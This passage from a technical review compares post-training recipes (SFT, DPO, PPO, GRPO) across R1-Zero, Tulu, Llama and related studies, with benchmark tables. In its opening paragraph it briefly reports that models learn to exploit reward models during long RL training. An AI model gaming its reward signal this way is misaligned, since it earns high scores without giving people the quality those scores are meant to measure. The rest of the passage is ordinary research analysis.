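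R1-Zero shows that RL with a checkable reward can teach a base model to solve problems, but no part of that reward measured whether people liked the answers, and the model's chat scores were low. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning because a model finds ways to exploit them during long training. Even in R1's last stage, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Testing whether preference optimization can start from a base model requires training one with RL on a preference reward.

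### Preference rewards on base models

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran this test for general chat. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 7,500 real user requests, with rewards from Skywork, an existing reward model trained on preference data. Some runs started from the base model with a prompt that described the format. Others started after SFT on about 6,000 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for a separate set of prompts.

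They mainly wanted to know whether chat models benefit from writing out a plan before they answer, so they trained each model with and without this step. The table shows the runs without a plan, which are ordinary RLHF. WildBench compares answers to difficult user requests with GPT-4's answers, on a scale from −100 to 100. The creative writing score ranges from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Creative writing |
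|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | −87.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| | SFT | −10.6 | 26.8 | 5.1 | 75.2 |
| | GRPO | −4.8 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 47.5 |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 33.2 | 46.7 | 16.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| | SFT | −0.9 | 28.8 | 8.0 | 61.9 |
| | GRPO | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 28.9 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 60.9 |

Preference optimization turned both the Llama and Qwen base models into usable chat models without demonstrations. GRPO alone roughly matched SFT alone on chat scores for Llama and clearly beat it for Qwen. This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that an SFT phase is always necessary, because it involves general chat, a preference reward and models of ordinary size.

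SFT still helped Llama a great deal, adding 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 38 on WildBench over GRPO alone. For Qwen, it added only 3 and 16. With planning, Qwen scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2 whether or not it had SFT first, while Llama scored 34.0 without SFT and 52.3 with it. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models can already follow instructions, and they report that Qwen's developers used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining. If so, Qwen had less to gain from SFT because pretraining had already covered some of the same material.

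The SFT advantage might also be smaller than it looks. The demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so they may have taught better content as well as the form of an answer. The RL runs were short, at about 120 steps, and the base models had more to learn. These runs don't show whether the Llama model would have caught up with more training.

Bhaskar and colleagues emphasize that base Llama, trained with planning and no SFT, beat Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on chat. It scored 7.2 against −7.0 on WildBench and 34.0 against 32.1 on AlpacaEval 2. But it averaged lower across all seven benchmarks (28.7 against 30.8) and scored 56.2 against 70.0 on a general knowledge test. Meta's model has to do many things that this reward model doesn't measure.

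The reward model mattered about as much as the SFT stage. When the researchers replaced Skywork with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, Llama with SFT and GRPO scored only −10.2 on WildBench and 30.9 on AlpacaEval 2, close to what GRPO achieved from the base model with Skywork. GRPO also lowered the IFEval score from 50.5 to 36.8 in the Llama runs that started from SFT. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward model, which they say cannot detect whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding commas.

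### Whether SFT narrows what RL can find

An SFT stage makes some good answers more frequent, but it may also make others so rare that RL never samples them. Guo and colleagues gave this as a reason for leaving SFT out of R1-Zero. Their results don't test it properly, because the RL runs they compared differed in other ways. After cold-start SFT and the first RL stage, R1 scored 74.0 on AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9, which is consistent with SFT limiting exploration. But that RL stage also rewarded staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also limited answers to 32,768 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's limit doubled late in training and its accuracy jumped when it did.

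Zeng and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Mistral Small 24B. They trained it with SFT for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 short worked solutions to maths problems, then ran RL on both of these models and on the base model. The SFT models started well ahead, but the base model overtook them during RL, and the model with 500 steps of SFT ended up worst. That model also less often checked its own work or went through alternative cases. The researchers saw a similar effect with general SFT data.

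The solutions in this experiment were short, with little checking or backtracking. A model trained to imitate them is less likely to produce the long, self-correcting answers that RL would reward. Zeng and colleagues suggest that SFT on longer reasoning might avoid the problem. The finding therefore concerns this kind of demonstration at least as much as SFT in general, and it comes from one model.

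In Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiments, by contrast, about 750 steps of SFT improved the final result on nearly every chat measure. The two studies differ in several ways, including model size, but the most plausible explanation for the different results is that they reward different things. In maths, a base model can discover by trial that checking its work increases its reward, and training on demonstrations without checking hinders this. In chat, good demonstrations already have most of the qualities that the reward model scores highly.

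Zero RL has limits on smaller models. Zeng and colleagues trained ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 8,000 maths problems each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All of them improved. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B from 21.2% to 75.0%. But when Mistral 7B trained on hard problems, it rarely earned a reward, its answers became longer without getting better, and training collapsed. Even in its successful run, many of its answers hit the length limit, and these were gibberish in several languages.

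A strict format requirement caused a similar collapse in Llama 3.1 8B. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer that didn't put its result in a box, training focused on the format and the model failed to learn the maths. Yet the same model can learn grade-school maths without SFT if the reward depends only on the answer. The precise layout that Raghavendra and colleagues required therefore probably contributed to DPO's failure on this base model in their maths experiments.

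RL can sometimes do more than strengthen what a model already does. After RL, Mistral Small 24B was eventually more likely to solve a problem in one attempt than the base model was in eight. Even with 128 attempts per problem, the trained model still led the base model by at least 13 percentage points. RL needs some successful answers to reinforce, but what it reinforces on easier problems can carry over to problems the base model almost never solved.

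Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, describe these as successive stages, in which the model first discovers new ways to solve problems and then sharpens them. They ran zero RL on a trillion-parameter model, which learned from fewer examples and performed better than their 104-billion-parameter model. Even at this size, the base model rarely reasoned in steps. They chose a version of the RL objective that lets every sampled token contribute to learning, because the standard version ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling.

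Plain zero RL again gave answers that were repetitive and hard to read, and their growing length made training unstable. Tang and colleagues therefore brought SFT back after the first RL stage. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut the parts it considered redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They then ran two more stages of RL. Tang and colleagues present the model's clear structure as something that emerged without hand-made designs, but selecting and trimming the solutions must have helped make them concise.

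Both R1 and the Ring model therefore include SFT, even though RL from a base model had worked. In each case, the SFT demonstrations came largely from a model trained by RL without prior SFT. SFT seems less necessary as the first stage of training than at some point in the pipeline, at least when people have to read the answers.

### DPO on a base model's own answers

These successes don't directly apply to DPO, which normally learns from a fixed set of pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that removes one of the differences from reinforcement learning. Each starting model wrote eight answers per prompt, the Skywork reward model scored them, and the pairs came from these answers. A base model trained this way learns from its own mistakes rather than from pairs of polished chat answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores for models that don't write a plan.

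| Preference training | Llama 3.1 8B, from base | Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, from base | Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 26.8 | 4.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 2.4 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 32.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 40.2 | 2.9 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 29.8 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |

DPO barely changed base Llama, even though it trained on the model's own answers. On base Qwen, DPO got about two-fifths of the way to GRPO's score. One likely reason for the difference between DPO and GRPO is that DPO's answers all came from the model before training. If base Llama writes almost nothing good, the chosen answers are only the least bad of eight, and they don't change during the run. GRPO samples again as the model improves, so the best answers in each group improve too.

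DPO also had a lower learning rate than GRPO ($3\times10^{-7}$ against $10^{-6}$) for about the same number of steps. Those settings added eight points to Llama after SFT, but a base model has much more to learn, and nobody tested a higher rate. However, GRPO's learning rate times its number of steps, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, was only about 0.0001. That is roughly an eighth of the figure for the Zephyr run that trained a base model with DPO alone. If each GRPO step made a single update, very small weight changes can turn a base model into a fair chat model, which makes the low learning rate a less convincing explanation for DPO's failure on the base model.

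Sampling during training doesn't guarantee success either, since PPO failed completely on base Qwen. PPO relies on a second network that predicts rewards, and Guo and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on maths problems until they tuned one of its settings. A single failed PPO run may therefore be weak evidence about base models.

The results further weaken the reference claim, because a raw base model evidently causes no problems as the reference when the penalty for drifting from it is very small. GRPO's penalty had a weight of 0.001 in these runs. R1-Zero's penalty was also very small, and the researchers replaced its reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

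It is unclear whether DPO fails on base models because of its loss or because its data never changes. One could save the answers a base model writes during a successful GRPO run, form pairs from them, and train the same base model on those pairs with DPO. The pairs would range from rambling text to good answers. If DPO worked on them, the usual preference data would be the cause of the failure. If it still failed at a well-chosen learning rate, the cause would be the loss or the lack of fresh samples.

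## What developers of released models do

The published recipes for InstructGPT, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 all put SFT before preference optimization. This agreement looks like evidence that the order is necessary. Tunstall and colleagues treat the InstructGPT recipe as such evidence, presenting the failure of their DPO-only run as a replication of a result from the InstructGPT paper.

### What InstructGPT tested

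Ouyang and colleagues didn't run PPO on a GPT-3 that had skipped SFT. They started PPO from the SFT model and compared the result with plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, the SFT model, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. Labelers preferred the prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to the prompted GPT-3, and the PPO model to the SFT model, but these comparisons don't show how PPO would have done without SFT.

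The comparison with the public collections comes closest to an ablation, because it changes the demonstrations. The collections, FLAN and T0, consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about a million examples from each. In comparisons with the model trained on 13,000 labeler demonstrations, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, whereas InstructGPT won 73.4%. The right kind of demonstration therefore mattered far more than the number. (The demonstrations also had the advantage of matching the test prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers.)

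Preference judgments already influenced the SFT stage in 2022. The SFT model began to overfit after going through the demonstrations once, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving. They then used the reward model to choose the final SFT model.

### Meta's move to selected answers

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. When the team checked a sample, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Meta therefore shifted its annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than a million of them. It used these to train reward models, had the language model generate several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward, a method called rejection sampling. Only the last round of training added PPO.

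Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, such algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Training went through several rounds, each with an SFT stage and a DPO stage. Many of the demonstrations again came from rejection sampling, which typically kept the best of 10 to 30 answers from the latest model.

Rejection sampling makes SFT a way of training on preferences. The loss is unchanged, but human comparisons determine, through the reward model, which answers the model learns to imitate. After the first round, those answers also come from a model already trained with DPO, so "SFT first" describes each round better than the whole process.

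The method needs a model that can already answer, because if good answers are very rare, even the best of 30 will usually be bad (the cold-start problem). Someone has to supply the first demonstrations, or at least a prompt that makes good answers more common.

### Tulu 2

The Tulu models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and code. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 demonstrations. About 114,000 were conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Another 100,000 came from FLAN, half of them with worked reasoning. Most of the rest were answers by GPT models, along with the LIMA examples and 140 items about the model's name and makers.

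This mix replaced an older one of 490,445 demonstrations. The change improved average results by 13% at 7 billion parameters but only 1% at 70 billion, so Ivison and colleagues suggest that the quality of demonstrations may matter less for larger models.

For the preference stage, they copied the Zephyr settings, running three passes of DPO over UltraFeedback with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The table shows the smallest and largest models. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

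| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | – | – | 12.0 | 41.8 | 51.2 |
| After SFT | 73.9 | 6.30 | 34.0 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 85.1 | 6.27 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | – | – | 55.5 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| After SFT | 86.6 | 7.49 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 53.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | 95.1 | 7.89 | 71.5 | 67.8 | 35.8 |

SFT brought nearly all the improvement in maths and exam knowledge, though part of the maths gain probably came from GSM8K training problems in the FLAN data. DPO mainly raised the chat scores, and at 7 billion parameters the only chat score it raised was AlpacaEval. After DPO, answers were also 15% longer at 7 billion and 40% longer at 70 billion, and GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores.

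Both stages reduced multilingual performance in these two models. DPO lowered the 70B model's TydiQA score by almost 18 points, enough to reduce its average across all tests. Ivison and colleagues point out that neither stage deliberately included multilingual data.

### Tulu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from the Llama 3.1 base models and used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like R1-Zero's training, RLVR relies on answers that a program can check.

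The SFT mix has 939,344 prompts, about half of them in maths and programming. The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and generally had GPT-4o write new ones otherwise. Removing parts of the mix from the 8B training data shows what they contributed:

- Without the maths data, GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1.
- Without the synthetic prompts written for invented personas, which included many checkable instructions, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6.
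- Without WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

Average scores kept rising as the team used more of the mix, and GSM8K scores improved a lot, right up to the full mix. In the UltraChat sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, by contrast, the benefit for chat levelled off at around 20,800 demonstrations.

Lambert and colleagues made preference pairs much as the Zephyr team had, by collecting four models' answers to each prompt, but they used GPT-4o to rate the answers. Some pairs included an answer from the Tulu SFT model itself, and adding these pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding prompts brought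 no average improvement.

The team used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_\theta(y_l)\right)$$

They set $\beta$ to 5, far above the usual 0.1. But for two answers of 271 tokens each, the average length in Meta's preference data, this has the same effect as a $\beta$ of about 0.018 in ordinary DPO, which is close to the low values that worked best for Mistral in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained for one pass over the pairs, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for the 8B model and $2\times10^{-7}$ for the 70B model.

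The team found these settings through a search in which preference training usually failed to help. Starting from an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7, they tried eleven combinations of loss and settings on UltraFeedback. Only two beat the checkpoint, both with length-normalized DPO, and the better one scored 57.3. Ordinary DPO reached 55.2, PPO at best 55.5, and SimPO at best 52.9. By this measure, preference training with a poorly chosen loss or settings was worse than none, though the average covers many skills besides chat and so hides any improvement in conversation.

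The gains were much larger with the final data and settings. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems, HumanEval tests programming, and the average covers twelve tests.

| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
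| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO at least roughly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score and, unlike in Tulu 2, also improved maths considerably. It lowered the safety score by 5 to 6 points. RLVR improved results a little at 8 billion parameters and almost not at all at 70 billion. At 405 billion, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

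### Which checkpoint to start from

Lambert and colleagues took some care in choosing the starting model for each stage. They ran SFT with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and kept the best run. The average scores of five runs at 8 billion parameters were within 0.3 points of each other, but three runs at 70 billion ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. This 2.6-point spread is not much smaller than the 3.6 points that DPO later added, so a single run can mislead about how much a stage helps. Averaging the weights of different runs gave no clear advantage.

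Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from two starting points, a DPO checkpoint and the weaker SFT checkpoint it was trained from. Both reached the same training reward, but the SFT checkpoint moved further from its starting point to reach it, as measured by KL divergence. They also found that a stronger starting point usually gave better results on test problems. The preference stage was therefore helpful before RLVR but not essential.

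Neither Tulu report contains a run that skips SFT. Their DPO experiments therefore measure what DPO adds to an SFT model and don't show whether DPO would have worked without SFT.

Running DPO directly on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, would have taken little compute. One run of the final 8B DPO stage took 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the base model, preference pairs and code are public. This run would be a better test than the Zephyr ablation in some ways, because it would use over four times as many pairs and a much weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model. It would still need its own learning rate search.

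Lambert and colleagues' RLVR setup would also help a base model by directly training it to stop. It gives a penalty of 10, as large as the reward for a correct answer, to any answer that doesn't end with the end-of-sequence token. DPO on well-formed pairs does little to teach a model to stop.

### Open models since 2025

The Allen Institute's next models kept the same three stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes applying the Tulu 3 recipe to OLMo 2, with more emphasis on RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in two main versions, Think for long reasoning and Instruct for shorter, more direct answers.

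*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, lists the training stages of several open models. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B both went through SFT and then DPO. A third version, RL-Zero, starts from the same base model and skips SFT, but like R1-Zero it was trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model from 2026, was also trained with SFT first, but the later stages came in a different order. After SFT, its developers ran reinforcement learning, then DPO, and then a final alignment stage.

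Other researchers also reuse the sequence. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, trained the Olmo 3 7B base model with two passes of SFT on the institute's public data, then one pass of DPO and 450 steps of GRPO. The DPO coefficient was again 5.

### A larger stage with more to teach

Evidence that a few thousand demonstrations can be enough might lead one to expect SFT to have shrunk. In the open recipes, it grew.

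| Model | SFT data | Preference data | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 prompts | rankings for 33,000 prompts | PPO on 31,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | 27,540 demonstrations | more than 1 million comparisons | rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Tulu 2 (2023) | 326,154 demonstrations | UltraFeedback, up to 64,000 pairs | none |
| Tulu 3 8B (2024) | 939,344 prompts | 271,409 pairs | RLVR on about 30,000 prompts |

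People wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT and Llama 2, and both had many more comparisons than demonstrations. A ranking of four to nine answers yields 6 to 36 comparisons. In the Tulu recipes, models wrote most of the answers, which made demonstrations cheap, and they make up 78% of the combined SFT and preference data for Tulu 3 8B. Raghavendra and colleagues often found that a 25% share of demonstrations worked best, but this was for training on one skill at a time with at most 20,000 examples.

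A large SFT stage teaches the model to answer in the right form, which takes few demonstrations, and transfers skills from stronger models, which takes many. Preference optimization probably depends much more on the first than on the second, so the size of the SFT stage in a modern recipe is a poor guide to how many demonstrations preference optimization needs.

The larger stage also uses more compute. For the biggest InstructGPT model, SFT used less than a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. For Tulu 3 70B, the running times Lambert and colleagues report work out to 3,200 GPU-hours for SFT, about 1,200 for DPO and 2,900 for RLVR.

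### Why a stage survives

SFT takes enough resources that a team has a reason to cut it if it adds nothing. Researchers at the Allen Institute tested many versions of the data against a fixed set of benchmarks and kept the SFT stage, which is good evidence that it improves the final model. But this doesn't show that SFT is necessary, because another recipe might reach the same result without it.

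Developers also fit the rest of a recipe to the SFT stage. Tulu 3 includes answers from the SFT model in its preference data, chose its DPO settings on SFT checkpoints, and started its RLVR reward model from SFT weights. Removing SFT from such a pipeline would probably worsen the results, even if a pipeline designed without it could do well. A fair test would require choosing the data and settings again, which is much more work than deleting a stage and seldom a priority for a team with a model to release.

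The recipes are also not independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate discoveries would be. Tulu 2 took its DPO settings from Zephyr, Tulu 3 adapted UltraFeedback's method of making preference pairs, and OLMo 2 adopted the Tulu 3 recipe. Ouyang and colleagues had also followed earlier work on summarization.

Publication adds another bias, since teams report the recipe that worked and few of those that failed. Even Lambert and colleagues, who are unusually open about failures, report no attempt to run DPO on a base model. Developers of the strongest models often publish no recipe. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that no developer of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released the post-training data for those models. Some may well have tried preference optimization without SFT, but outsiders can't tell whether it failed.
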